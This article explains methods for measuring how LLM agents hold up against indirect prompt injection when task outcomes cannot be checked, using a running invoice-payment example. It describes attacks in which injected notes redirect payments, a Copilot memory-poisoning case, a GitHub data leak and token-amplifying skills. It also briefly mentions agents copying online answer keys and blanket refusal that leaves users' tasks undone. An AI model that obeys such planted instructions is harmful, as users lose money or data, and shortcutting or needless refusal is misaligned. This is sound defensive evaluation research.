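# Evaluating the robustness of LLM agents when task outcomes cannot be observed

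## Why task outcomes go unobserved and what is compared instead

Robustness tests for AI agents measure whether an agent still does its job when someone plants hostile material where the agent will encounter it. An agent here is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools (such as a mailbox search, a web browser or a payment service) and reading what they return. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. Tools matter most for robustness because any tool result can contain text written by someone else.

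The usual test counts how many tasks the agent completes with and without an attack. Often nobody can tell whether each task was completed correctly, so evaluators instead compare how the agent behaved in the two conditions and treat a difference as a sign that the attack did damage.

### Disruption, process cost and compromise

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a supplier's October invoice in a mailbox and pay it. The agent searches the mail, opens an attachment, reads the amount and account number, calls the payment tool and tells the user that the bill is paid. The *trajectory* is the record of that run, consisting of what the agent read, the actions it took with their arguments, and its final message. The *task outcome* is whether the right supplier received the right sum exactly once. The trajectory may not show the task outcome, since the final message is only the agent's account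 of what happened.

An *indirect prompt injection* is a hostile instruction placed in material that the agent reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, give the example of an invoice containing an instruction to forward the invoice to an outside address. Whether such a line is an attack depends on more than its wording. An agent summarising a document should treat the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below" as content, while an agent whose user told it to follow the document's instructions should obey it. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark paper, classifies planted content as an attack when it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. For example, an invoice may determine how much the user owes, but not who else receives a copy.

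To see what an injection does, evaluators run the same task without it (the *benign run*) and with it (the *adversarial run*). The comparison tests the injection only if the hostile content reached the agent during the run (*exposure*). For example, an agent that finds the right email at once may never open the one containing the injection.

An adversarial input can have three effects, which can occur separately. *Disruption* is a drop in the probability that the agent completes the user's task correctly. *Process overhead* is extra steps, tokens, time or money, whatever the outcome. *Compromise* means that the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

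| What the agent does after reading the hostile text | Invoice correctly paid? | Extra work? | Attacker's goal reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the supplier as usual | Yes | No | No |
| Rereads the whole email thread, then pays the supplier | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pays the supplier and forwards the invoice to the attacker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pays the attacker's account instead | No | No | Yes |
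| Stops and refuses to continue | No | No | No |

One unpaid invoice does not establish disruption, because disruption concerns a probability and the agent might have failed on that occasion anyway. The attacker's intention does not determine whether disruption occurred either. Chang and colleagues label an attack "task preserving" when the attacker wants the user's task done properly alongside something unauthorised, and they keep that label even if the agent then botches the task. They want evaluators to report separately what actually happened.

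### The success ratio

Where outcomes are observable, robustness has a simple measure. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide the agent's success rate under some perturbation by its success rate under baseline conditions, and cap the result at 1:

R = min(Acc_perturbed / Acc_baseline, 1)

They compute the ratio for injected tool faults, for changes to the tools' data formats and naming, and for rewordings of the user's instruction. They exclude adversarial attacks, but the same calculation works for those, with the success rate when the injection is present as the numerator.

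The group publishes its scores on a leaderboard. One of its tests is the airline part of τ-bench, a customer-service simulation in which agents change bookings and issue refunds. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 79.5% accuracy for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with ratios of 1.000 under tool faults, 0.919 under format changes and 1.000 under rewording, which average 0.973. If 79.5% is the baseline, the success rate under format changes is about 73%.

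Because the ratio is capped, an agent scores 1.000 whether its performance held steady or improved under perturbation. The ratio is also relative to the agent's own baseline, so a mediocre agent can look very robust. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which covers 15 agents on two benchmarks, the highest robustness score, 0.99, belongs to an agent with 50.3% accuracy. Neither limitation is serious as long as readers also see the baseline.

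The harder requirement is the *outcome check*, in which a test, a human or a judge model decides whether the task succeeded. Even benchmark designers, who choose the tasks and write the answer keys in advance, get this wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answers and ambiguous specifications. Measured accuracy rose significantly once they dropped the faulty tasks. Their second benchmark, GAIA, poses general research questions. Princeton researchers found many cases of agents going straight to online copies of its answers, so a correct answer did not prove that the agent had done the work.

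### Where no outcome check exists

Outside benchmarks, evaluators usually have no answer key to score an agent against. One reason is that prices, stock and page layouts on live websites change between the benign run and the adversarial run, so a key may be wrong within days. Evaluators also cannot reset someone else's shop or supplier portal to its earlier state, and cannot reasonably pay the same real invoice dozens of times to estimate a success rate.

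Open-ended work poses a different problem, which more access would not solve. If a user asks for a briefing on which suppliers to keep, many different briefings would be acceptable. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, lists four properties that make language models hard to check: open-ended output, several valid responses per input, sensitivity to context and non-determinism. The paper adds that human labellers may disagree about what is correct. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents after each change, makes the same point about agents, because they often have a distribution of acceptable behaviours rather than a single correct one. A judge model can grade such work, but it makes errors too.

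Harm can also occur after the outcome has been checked. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which the injection was in an ordinary-looking document about Albert Einstein. Copilot produced the summary the user wanted and asked whether it had been helpful. The user's reply, positive or negative, caused Copilot to store a malicious instruction in its memory, and that instruction influenced later conversations. An outcome check at the end of the summary would have correctly recorded a success. In the invoice case, a stored rule might change the payee on next month's bill, long after the evaluator has finished assessing the current one.

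Finally, evaluators often work from logs, which may omit the state of the world after the agent acted. For example, a log may show that the agent sent a certain sum to a certain account. Evaluators would need records that nobody saved to check whether the account belonged to the supplier and whether the bill had already been paid.

It is often easier to check whether an agent fulfilled the attacker's task than whether it fulfilled the user's. To find out whether the agent mailed an invoice to a particular address, for example, an evaluator can search the log for that address. Many evaluations of defences lead with the *attack success rate*, the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is reached, but this rate doesn't show whether the agent completed the user's task. *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on hardening agents against injection, scores the two tasks separately. Φ_adv(τ) equals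 1 if the trajectory τ fulfils the attacker's task, and Φ_u(τ) equals 1 if it fulfils the user's. An agent that halts before the unauthorised action scores 0 on both, because the attack has failed but the user's invoice is still unpaid.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also objects that blanket refusal, used as a defence, may lower the attack success rate while leaving the user with nothing. AgentDojo, a benchmark for injection attacks, therefore checks the user's task and the attacker's separately. Refusal is easy to spot in a log, but a failure is harder to spot when the agent ignores the planted instruction, then loses track of which invoice it had open and pays the wrong one. An attack can also succeed without stopping the user's task. In an attack that Chang and colleagues class as task preserving, a coding agent connected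 to GitHub published private data while resolving the issue its user had asked it to resolve. A high attack success rate there would be a poor measure of how often the user's own task failed.

### Comparing two runs instead of checking one

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. A *test oracle* is a means of determining whether a program's output is correct. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define the oracle problem as the challenge of distinguishing the desired, correct behaviour for a given input from potentially incorrect behaviour. Testers have no set of correct answers against which to check a weather simulation or an agent working in a mailbox.

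*Metamorphic testing*, which T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed in 1998, checks a relation between runs, so the tester does not need to know the correct output for any of them. The tester transforms a source input in a known way to make a follow-up input, runs the program on both, and checks whether the two outputs have the expected relation. Terragni gives the example of squaring. A tester who does not know the square of a large number still knows that the number's negative must have the same square. Formally, a metamorphic relation is an implication, R_i ⇒ R_o. If the inputs satisfy R_i (one is the negative of the other), the outputs must satisfy R_o (they are equal). The tester writes the relation once and can apply it to any number of inputs without labelling them.

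Researchers had already applied the method to systems that act in the world. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) cites two test frameworks for self-driving software, DeepTest and DeepRoad, which alter the scene in ways that should not affect driving decisions and check whether the decisions change. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveys several relations for language-model agents. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tests agents on perturbed tasks and requires the same end state, even if the text differs. *ASSURE* (Gao, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tests AI-powered browser extensions with relations that include manipulating hidden text on a page, which is close to an injection test. Another system in the survey looks for tasks that an agent completed by an inefficient route, and so measures something like the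 efficiency of the process.

An end-state relation is the natural choice for disruption, but checking it requires the end state. When the end state is unobserved, the evaluator can compare trajectories instead, using the relation that *hostile content irrelevant to the task should not change how the agent does the task*. R_i holds when the two runs differ only in the presence of that content. R_o holds when their trajectories differ no more than repeated runs of the unchanged task would. The measured difference between benign and adversarial trajectories is a *behavioural proxy* for the unobserved outcome. It can produce a *false alarm*, which is a signal when no disruption occurred, or a *miss*, which is a disruption that produces no signal.

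This relation is weaker than the one about squares. A proper metamorphic relation is a necessary property of a correct program, so any violation exposes a fault, but a correct agent need not do the task in the same way each time. An agent that notices the planted line, warns the user and then pays the supplier has changed its behaviour, arguably for the better. Satisfying the relation also doesn't show that an agent is correct. *Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing learned control policies, notes that even genuine metamorphic relations are necessary but not sufficient for correctness. For example, an agent that mistakenly pays September's invoice in both runs satisfies the relation but fails the task both times. This doesn't matter for measuring disruption, since the attack changed nothing. But if the comparison covers only the sequence of tools, it misses real disruption when an attack makes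 the agent enter a wrong amount while taking the usual steps.

The best evidence on how often a violated relation points to a real fault comes from ordinary language tasks. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collected 191 relations from the literature, implemented 36, and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. The tasks were question answering, logical inference between sentences, sentiment analysis and extracting relations between entities. On average, 18% of tests violated the relation being tested. The test most similar to an injection test added a random, irrelevant sentence to the end of the input. The sentence was harmless and should not have changed the answer, but 11% of these tests violated the relation.

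The three researchers then divided a sample of violations among themselves and judged each by hand. About 62% were real faults (true positives), and the rest were false alarms. (The introduction gives the sample size as 937 and garbles the label on the rate. The results section gives 967 and clearly labels the 62% as true positives, which Terragni confirms in the later column.) They drew three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so the 62% is an average over kinds of test, not the chance that a violation picked at random from the full set is real.

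The most common cause of false alarms was a transformation that changed the input too much or too little. In a question about the capital of Chile, one deliberate misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", so a different answer was weak evidence of a fault in the model. Other false alarms came from the comparison of outputs. The similarity score treated two ways of saying that the answer was unknown as different answers, and it counted "son" and "successor" as a conflict although both correctly described how Charles II was related to Charles I. The inference task, which allows only three fixed answers, had no false alarms from output comparison.

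Repeating failing tests did not separate true positives from false positives. Cho and colleagues ran failing tests ten times in total, and 21% of the true positives and 23% of the false positives failed every time. Among false positives caused by a bad transformation, 46% failed every time, presumably because the input is still flawed on each run.

The 62% should not be used as an estimate for agents, because it comes from single answers to short texts by models that are now several generations old. An agent's trajectory can vary harmlessly in far more ways than a one-word label can, which would tend to raise the share of false alarms. Both causes have close counterparts in the invoice test. If the hostile email pushes the real invoice off the first page of search results, the agent has to search again even if it ignores the attack. If the agent opens the attachment before the covering email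 in one run and after it in the other, a strict comparison of steps will register a change that makes no difference to the supplier.

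## Making the benign and adversarial runs comparable

Suppose an agent takes nine steps to pay the October invoice when the mailbox is clean and fourteen when it contains a hostile email. The five extra steps are evidence about the attack only if the agent had the same task in both runs, the task was still possible in the second, and the agent read the hostile text. Anything else that could lengthen a run, such as the starting page, the model's settings or the amount of text to read, must also be the same. Published benchmarks have failed to meet most of these conditions, and in several cases this changed the result.

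### Is it still the same task?

The AgentDojo benchmark lets evaluators plant hostile text at set places in simulated bank, office and chat accounts. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, audited it and found tasks where the planted text had replaced the items and amounts on a bill that the agent was supposed to pay. Even an agent that ignored the attack could not pay that bill correctly. The team moved such injections and relaxed outcome checks that were too strict, such as one that failed an agent for sending an extra message alongside the correct one. Together, these repairs raised GPT-4o's success rate on user tasks under attack from 60.87% to 72.19%. The researchers report only the combined effect, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from moving the injections.

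Comparing behaviour instead of outcomes does not avoid the problem. An agent that finds no amount on the bill will probably look for it elsewhere, and the extra steps would look like an effect of the hostile instruction.

Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as the Same Task?*, propose that evaluators write down what defines a task and have a program check every edited test case before any agent runs. They call this specification an *executable task contract*. In their notation, a test case is z = (u, s₀, T), where u is the user's request, s₀ the initial state of the environment and T the set of tools. An edited test case is z′. The contract C contains protected facts P_C (the amount and currency), protected relations R_C (which payee the invoice names) and an authorised outcome Q_C (what counts as finishing the task). The task is the same if all three are unchanged:

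SameTask_C(z, z′) ⇔ P_C(z′) = P_C(z) ∧ R_C(z′) = R_C(z) ∧ Q_C(z′) ≡ Q_C(z)

This is one of four checks. The edited case must also be *well-formed* (K), meaning that no required field is missing. The edit must be a *permitted* one (L_C), which for the invoice means that it touches only the note field. And the task must still be *feasible* (F_C), so that at least one plan on the contract's list of accepted plans still reaches the original outcome. A test case is valid if it passes all four:

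Valid_C(z → z′) = K ∧ L_C ∧ SameTask_C ∧ F_C

| Edit to the invoice task | Check that fails | Valid test? |
|---|---|---|
| The note tells the agent to pay B instead of A | None | Yes |
| A required field is missing | Well-formed | No |
| The instruction is in a field that is off limits | Permitted edit | No |
| The invoice's trusted payee changes from A to B | Same task | No |
| Every approved payment route is down | Feasible | No |
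| The main payment route is down but the backup works | None, if the contract permits route changes | Yes |

The hostile note and the payee swap can both lead an agent to pay B, but paying B is correct only after the swap, when the trusted record requires it. With the hostile note, the right payee is still A, so an agent that pays B has failed.

The last row of the table matters more for behavioural comparisons than for outcome checks. An agent that has to use the backup route completes the same task by different steps, and those steps would show up as a difference when trajectories are compared. Shahriyar and colleagues permit route changes only in a side study. Their main contracts allow only edits to the note, which is safer for anyone who plans to compare steps.

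Replaying a saved correct sequence of actions on an edited case shows whether that sequence still works, but it is weak evidence of whether the task is the same. In a test on 96 small simulated cases, exhaustive search showed that 64 were valid, but the saved solution worked on only 32 of those. In the other 32, the main route had been disabled or renamed, but an approved alternative still worked. The saved solution also worked on 16 cases that were invalid because the edit had added an extra acceptable recipient.

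Contracts depend on someone's judgement about what defines the task. Shahriyar and colleagues judged the same 192 edited cases under three contracts. The one that accepted only the main route admitted 64 cases, the one that also accepted the backup admitted 80, and the one that deliberately ignored the recipient admitted 128. A contract is easy to write for an invoice but much harder for a briefing on which suppliers to keep, because the briefing has no short list of protected facts and no clear outcome. But since a contract concerns the test case rather than the agent's result, an evaluator who can't find out whether the supplier got the money can still verify that the hostile email did not change the amount, the payee or the payment tool.

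### What a similarity threshold lets through

Research on adversarial text often uses a rule that is easier to apply, which accepts an edit if the distance between its *embedding* and the original's is below a threshold. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces from a text, and similar texts have embeddings that lie near each other. Shahriyar and colleagues compared this rule with their contracts on 96 tasks involving email, payments, calendars and access control, using 32 for development and 64 for testing.

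Each test task came in 28 versions: the original, 13 benign edits, 10 hostile notes, two substitutions that changed the task (such as a payee swap) and two versions with a deleted field. That makes 1,792 test cases. Four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each ran every case under two prompts, one of which warned that notes are untrusted, producing 14,336 trajectories. The researchers scored the same stored trajectories under each rule, so the scores could differ only because the rules included different test cases.

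They set each threshold so that 95% of the benign edits in the development tasks fell within it. Across four embedding models and a distance that matches the two texts token by token, the thresholds admitted 75–100% of the task-changing substitutions and rejected 24–45% of the 640 valid hostile notes. This happened because a hostile note adds a sentence or more to the record, which moves the embedding a long way, while a payee swap replaces one name. Stricter thresholds did not fix this. One rejected all 640 hostile notes but still admitted 32 of the 128 substitutions.

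The paper also proves when a distance threshold ε preserves the payee. Two versions of the invoice are linked if their distance is at most ε. The rule preserves the payee on every pair it accepts if and only if all versions in each connected group name the same payee. If a chain of small edits leads from an invoice naming A to one naming B, at least one link changes the payee and still passes. Nothing in an ordinary embedding model ensures that such invoices are kept apart.

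These errors changed the robustness scores. The counts below show how many of the 64 test tasks had at least one successful attack under the prompt without a warning. The threshold here uses the embedding model MiniLM and cosine distance, which compares the directions of the two embeddings.

| Model | Threshold only | Threshold and contract | Contract only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64 | 64 | 64 |
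| Mistral-7B | 64 | 26 | 48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 64 | 46 | 61 |

With the threshold alone, Mistral looked vulnerable on all 64 tasks. Adding the contract reduced that to 26, a fall of 59.4 percentage points (95% interval 50.0 to 67.2). On the other 38 tasks, every success credited to the attacker came from a substitution, presumably because Mistral had acted on the altered record, as any obedient agent would. But 26 underestimates Mistral's vulnerability to hostile notes, because the threshold had also discarded 367 of the 640 valid notes. With the contract alone, the count is 48. The size of the correction also depends on the distance measure. With MiniLM and the token-by-token distance, adding the contract reduced the count from 64 to 45.

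Qwen2.5 has a similar problem, even though its task count did not change. Under the token-by-token threshold, 128 of the 334 attack runs counted as successes were substitutions, and the contract excluded them, leaving 206. The task count stayed at 64 because each task still had at least one genuine success. A behavioural proxy that averages over runs would have included all 128 substitutions in its average.

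The study used deliberately structured test cases and small models, so it shows that loose validity rules can overturn a conclusion, but not how often they have done so in published evaluations.

### Did the agent read the hostile text?

Even in a valid test case, the agent may never see the planted text. In their controlled tasks, Shahriyar and colleagues gave the agent the record at the start. They also ran 36 AgentDojo tasks in banking, office work and Slack, where agents choose their own tools. They recorded exposure separately from validity and outcome, counting a run as exposed if the planted text appeared in the tool messages shown to the model. Of the 2,592 hostile runs, only 1,089 (42%) were exposed.

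The unexposed runs make any effect of the attack on behaviour look smaller. If the hostile text added five steps whenever an agent read it, the average over all 2,592 runs would rise by only about two. The unexposed runs also make the agent look more robust, because the attack success rate treats a run in which it never met the attack the same as one in which it read the instruction and declined to follow it.

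*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) shows how misleading the combined figure can be. Rashidi planted hostile text in the output of one of the first five tool calls across 20 scenarios. Against GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate fell from 60% at the first call to 20% at the second, 10% at the third and zero after that. The drop at the second call is weak evidence of growing resistance, because 13 of the 20 runs ended before the agent reached the text. Among runs that reached it, the attack succeeded in 12 of 18 at the first call and 4 of 7 at the second, which is not much of a decline given such small numbers. The fourth and fifth positions barely tested resistance, because the scenarios needed only three tool calls.

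Rashidi counted an agent as exposed if it had made at least as many tool calls as the hostile text's position in the expected order of calls. That can go wrong when an agent calls tools in a different order, as happened in one of his calendar scenarios. Checking what the tools returned is more reliable, although a search for the exact hostile string may miss it in AgentDojo, which reformats tool outputs and breaks long injected text across lines. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of injection detectors, therefore makes the same tool call in the clean and the poisoned environment and labels the output as injected if the two results differ.

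Once exposure is recorded, unexposed adversarial runs can be dropped, but the benign runs need the same filter. Filtering only the adversarial runs creates a new bias, because agents that reach the hostile email may be the ones that searched longer to begin with. Comparing them with all the benign runs would then count steps they took before reading the email as effects of the attack. The benign runs are easier to filter if the clean mailbox contains a harmless email in the same position.

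The alternative is to force exposure to the hostile text. *RedTeamCUA* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, has a setting that carries out the early actions in advance and starts the agent at the point of injection, so an agent that would have failed to navigate there does not get credit for resisting. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan collected 85 agent trajectories and replayed each on the model under test from the point where the hostile text appears. The report includes the caveat that replaying a trajectory on a different model can produce unexpected behaviour. Because the model starts with a history of actions it might never have taken, the benign run has to start with the same history. Forced exposure measures only what the hostile text does to an agent that has read it, not how often an agent would come across it in ordinary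 use.

A behavioural proxy is well suited to runs in which the agent is exposed to an attack but the attacker gains nothing, because the attack success rate misses any disruption in them. The *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) covers 14,560 runs. One of its two scoring methods classed 7.6% of them as full or partial attack successes and 68.4% as explicit refusals. In another 21.6%, the hostile content reached the model but the run did not meet the criteria for full or partial success.

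### A harmless edit as a third arm

Even when the task is intact and the agent has read the planted text, a two-way comparison mixes two causes. The adversarial run contains a hostile instruction, and it also contains more text. The extra text can change the agent's steps by itself. A third arm separates these causes. It has an edit of similar length in the same position, with harmless content. If D is a behavioural measure, such as the average number of steps, then

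D_adversarial − D_benign = (D_adversarial − D_harmless) + (D_harmless − D_benign)

The first bracket is the effect of the hostile content, and the second is the effect of adding any text. In the invoice case, the harmless edit could be a note of the same length about the supplier's holiday opening hours.

The second bracket is not always zero. In the study by Shahriyar and colleagues, Mistral completed 54 of the 64 unedited tasks (84%) but only 652 of the 832 cases with benign edits (78%). Under the prompt that warned about notes, the figures were 92% and 78%. The other three models completed every case of both kinds. Without the benign-edit cases, a reader would have blamed the attacker for Mistral failures that ordinary notes also produced.

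Wording can matter as much as length. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, changed the names and descriptions of tools while keeping the tools, tasks, attacks and scoring the same. When they gave an ordinary AgentDojo tool a threatening name and description, GPT-4o-mini's success rate on user tasks that needed the tool fell from 33.93% to 28.57%, even though the agent called the tool in 99.6% of the relevant runs under either name. But success on tasks that did not use the tool rose by 5.24 points over the same comparison, although nothing those tasks depended on had changed. The researchers suspect something like drift in the hosted model over time, and call the effect on utility "suggestive rather than established". Without the second group of tasks as a control, the 5.36-point fall would have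 looked like much stronger evidence that wording alone can reduce task success.

Their results on another benchmark, MCPTox, are a stronger reason to include the third arm. There the attacker hides an instruction in a tool's description, and the tools have bland names such as "qubit" or "stone". Giving them explicitly threatening names lowered the attack success rate on GPT-5-mini from 32.02% to 21.02%, a drop of 11.00 points. Most of that drop cannot be attributed to the threatening meaning, because names with no threatening content that matched the threatening ones in token count, length and casing lowered the rate by 8.54 points. The remaining 2.46 points are about the size of the noise, since two arms with byte-for-byte identical inputs differed by 2.13 points. On Claude Haiku 4.5 the matched names had almost no effect, so a control that explains the result for one model may not explain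 it for another.

The best worked-out set of harmless edits comes from research on detecting injections. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations and flag hostile text. They compared each attack with several harmless cases at the same moment of the same task:

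- a *clean twin*, taken from the run without the injection;
- a *look-alike*, which puts a harmless notice in the attack's formatting;
- a *harmless instruction* to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

Standard probes flagged a median of 80% of clean twins and 98% of look-alikes in applications they had trained on. The usual evaluation had not revealed this because it compared attacked moments with other moments of the same runs. Under that evaluation, a classifier that used only position in the conversation and text length, with no data from the model, scored 0.91–0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.65–0.75 against clean twins and 0.59–0.65 against look-alikes. These results concern detectors, not agent behaviour, but the same error can affect a behavioural proxy based on token or step counts, because length and position directly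 affect those counts.

For agents that read screenshots, *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes three controls that keep the size and position of a hostile banner. The first replaces the words with gibberish of the same length, the second with a genuine interface instruction of similar length, and the third is a coloured rectangle without text. It is worth running more than one control because they can give different results. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of injection detectors, surrounding an instruction with a coherent harmless document lowered one detector's score, while meaningless padding of the same length raised it. Testing only one kind of filler would have led to the wrong conclusion about added text in general. For the invoice test, coherent text is the better default, since suppliers do not send gibberish and an agent might reasonably stop to investigate it.

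Exact matching is often impractical. *Agent Harness Awareness* (2026) uses the three-arm design to test, without an attack, whether agents choose better between two equivalent tools when they can see status information. One arm gives only the task, another adds a status panel with identical neutral values for both tools, and the third adds the same panel with real values. The neutral panel has the same fields and rows as the real one but not exactly the same number of tokens, so the researchers kept the token counts for readers to inspect. Evaluators of injections can also keep token counts when a harmless note is a few words shorter than the hostile one.

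### Holding everything else fixed

The remaining differences lie outside the planted text. *DIBench* (Hu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) closely controls these differences. It tests phone agents that must choose from a list on the screen, such as the cheapest hotel or the highest-rated restaurant. For commercial apps, the agent gets a screenshot from the moment of choice and a fixed record of the earlier steps, including searches, filters and sorting. The benign and injected versions have the same instruction, candidates and history, and differ only in the content the researchers drew onto the screenshot. Each version runs ten times by default, with matched random seeds (the numbers that determine a model's random choices).

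They count an attack as successful in run r only if the agent picks the attacker's target g on the injected screen and did not pick it in the benign run with the same seed:

E⁽ʳ⁾ = (choice_injected = g) ∧ (choice_benign ≠ g)

The second condition excludes cases where the agent would have chosen the target anyway. This matters in open-ended shopping tasks, where every listed item is acceptable and the attacker's item may be the agent's favourite.

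The rule can still count chance switches as successes. If the two runs are independent, an agent that ignores the injection and picks at random among four acceptable items will pick the target on the injected screen and something else on the benign screen with probability 1/4 × 3/4, or about 19%. Matched seeds reduce this probability only to the extent that the same seed leads to the same choice, and any change to the input can change the choice a seed produces. A simple safeguard is to also count switches in the opposite direction, from the target on the benign screen to another item on the injected one. Chance produces both kinds equally often, so subtracting the opposite switches from the switches to the target gives a better estimate of the attack's effect. Without that count, the attack success rates of 6–15% that several of the weaker attacks in *DIBench* produced are hard to interpret.

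Freezing the screen isolates a single decision and leaves out whatever the agent might have done earlier or later, including noticing the mistake. Hu and colleagues therefore also built three simulated apps in which agents carry out several steps with fixed menus and candidates.

On live systems, evaluators can rarely control the seed or restore the starting state, but they can alternate benign and adversarial runs so that a change to the model or the website affects both. Karamchandani and colleagues randomised the order of their AgentDojo arms within each round of repeats, and still could not explain why results changed on tasks that should have been unaffected. Evaluators need to run the unchanged task repeatedly to see how much its results usually vary.

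### Incapacity and resistance

An agent may fail to carry out an attacker's instruction because it resisted or because it could not perform the action. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate these cases in *Harness Matters*, a study of the *harness*, the software that connects a web agent's model to a browser. They pair every attack with a *usability task* that drops the hostile content and openly asks for the corresponding action. For example, if the attack tries to trigger an unsafe download, the usability task asks the agent to click the download button.

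Each attack then has one of three outcomes. It is an *attack success* if the agent carries out the unsafe action. If the agent doesn't, but completes the usability task, it is a *defence success*. If the agent fails at both, it is a *capability failure*, which Wu and colleagues leave out of the security score:

attack success rate = attack successes / (attack successes + defence successes)

Excluding capability failures matters most for weak agents. Agent-E had the lowest attack success rate of the six open-source harnesses, 20.24%, but nearly 39% of its attack tasks were capability failures. If those had counted as resistance, Agent-E would have appeared to withstand about 88% of attacks instead of 80%. Skyvern 2.0, the most capable harness, had about 15% capability failures and an attack success rate of 41.99%.

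The calibration is slightly uneven because it always counts successful attacks but counts failed ones only if the agent passes the usability task. One unlucky run of that task is enough to exclude a failed attack. When Wu and colleagues relabelled the capability failures in the most extreme ways, harness and model still had statistically significant effects on the outcome, so their main finding does not depend on this choice, although the individual percentages are less reliable.

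They also ran a version of the web attacks that kept the page and its suspicious elements but removed the hostile text. With the SeeAct harness, agents took the unsafe action in 50.00% of these "naive" injection tasks, compared with 49.37% of tasks with explicit attack text. In one example, an agent choosing a course filled in a credit-card field without any injected instruction to do so, apparently because it took the field for part of the form. An evaluator who compared the attacked page only with an ordinary course page would have attributed the unsafe action to the wording of the attack.

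Usability tasks measure whether the agent can do what the *attacker* wants, so they serve as a control for compromise. The control for disruption is the benign run, which shows whether the agent can do the *user's* task. In the AgentDojo experiments by Shahriyar and colleagues, agents completed between 0 and 7 of 12 office tasks without an attack, depending on the model and prompt. If an agent completes none of them, any change in its behaviour under attack is only a change in how it fails. When nobody can check the user's task, evaluators need other evidence that the agent can usually do it, such as its record on similar tasks with known answers.

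## Measuring how far behaviour has changed

Once the benign and adversarial runs are comparable, the evaluator has to put a number on the difference between them. The choice of measure matters because each one discards most of the trajectory. Take three runs of the October invoice task:

| Run | Tool calls |
|---|---|
| Benign | search, open invoice, check vendor, pay, confirm |
| Detour | search, open invoice, open link, open link, pay, confirm |
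| Payee swap | search, open invoice, check vendor, pay, confirm |

In the *detour run*, the agent twice opens a link in a hostile email and skips the vendor check, but pays the right supplier the right amount. In the *payee-swap run*, it makes the same calls as in the benign run but pays the attacker's account. The most common measures register a change only in the detour run, although the payee-swap run is the one that fails the task.

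### Steps, tokens and time

The coarsest measures compare totals. If the benign run has n_b calls and the adversarial run has n_a, the change can be given as the difference n_a − n_b or the ratio n_a / n_b. The detour run has six calls instead of five, an increase of 20%. The same calculations work for tokens, time and money. *LoopTrap* (2026), a paper on attacks that keep agents from finishing, calls its versions the *step amplification factor* and the *token amplification factor*.

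Totals, such as token use and running time, can be calculated from a log alone. They measure process overhead directly, so they suit attacks that aim to increase the user's bill. However, even a very large increase is weak evidence of disruption, because the agent may still complete its task. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Detour Hijacking*, built a malicious *skill*, a set of instructions that an agent can load, which sends the agent through unnecessary steps and then back to its task. Among runs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro that loaded the skill and completed the task, token use rose by 66.91% and running time by 92.45%, while the overall completion rate stayed about the same. In *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026), a similar attack drove Llama-3.3-70B to an average of 81,830 tokens per query. In 96.2% of cases, the attack succeeded and the model still finished the task, compared with a completion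 rate of 98.1% without the attack.

Some cost figures depend on an outcome check without looking as if they do. Liu and colleagues could restrict their percentages to completed tasks because they knew which tasks the agent had completed. Rabanser and colleagues do the same in their measure of how steady an agent's costs are over repeated runs:

C_res = exp(−average CV)

CV, the *coefficient of variation*, is the standard deviation of a resource's use divided by its mean, and the average is taken over resources such as money, time and API calls. The measure includes only successful runs, so that differences in resource use caused by failures do not count as inconsistency. An evaluator who cannot observe outcomes cannot exclude the failed runs, so those differences will be counted.

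Token totals also include the hostile text. Agents usually send the whole history back to the model at every step, so a long injection raises the total even if the agent ignores it. Lassiter and Bent give a cost formula that separates the model's input and output tokens, and a rise in output tokens is better evidence that the agent did something different. But a total of tokens or calls doesn't show what the agent did. If the agent had opened the link once instead of twice, the detour run would have had five calls, the same as the benign run.

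### Which tools the agent used

*Jaccard similarity* compares the sets of tools that appear in the two runs. If B is the benign set and A the adversarial set,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The benign and detour runs share four tools (search, open invoice, pay and confirm) out of the six that appear in either, so the Jaccard similarity is 4/6, or 0.67, and the Jaccard distance is 0.33. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) uses this similarity and several of the measures below to compare repeated runs of an agent. Jaccard similarity does not depend on the order, repetition or arguments of tool calls, so opening the link once or twenty times gives the same result.

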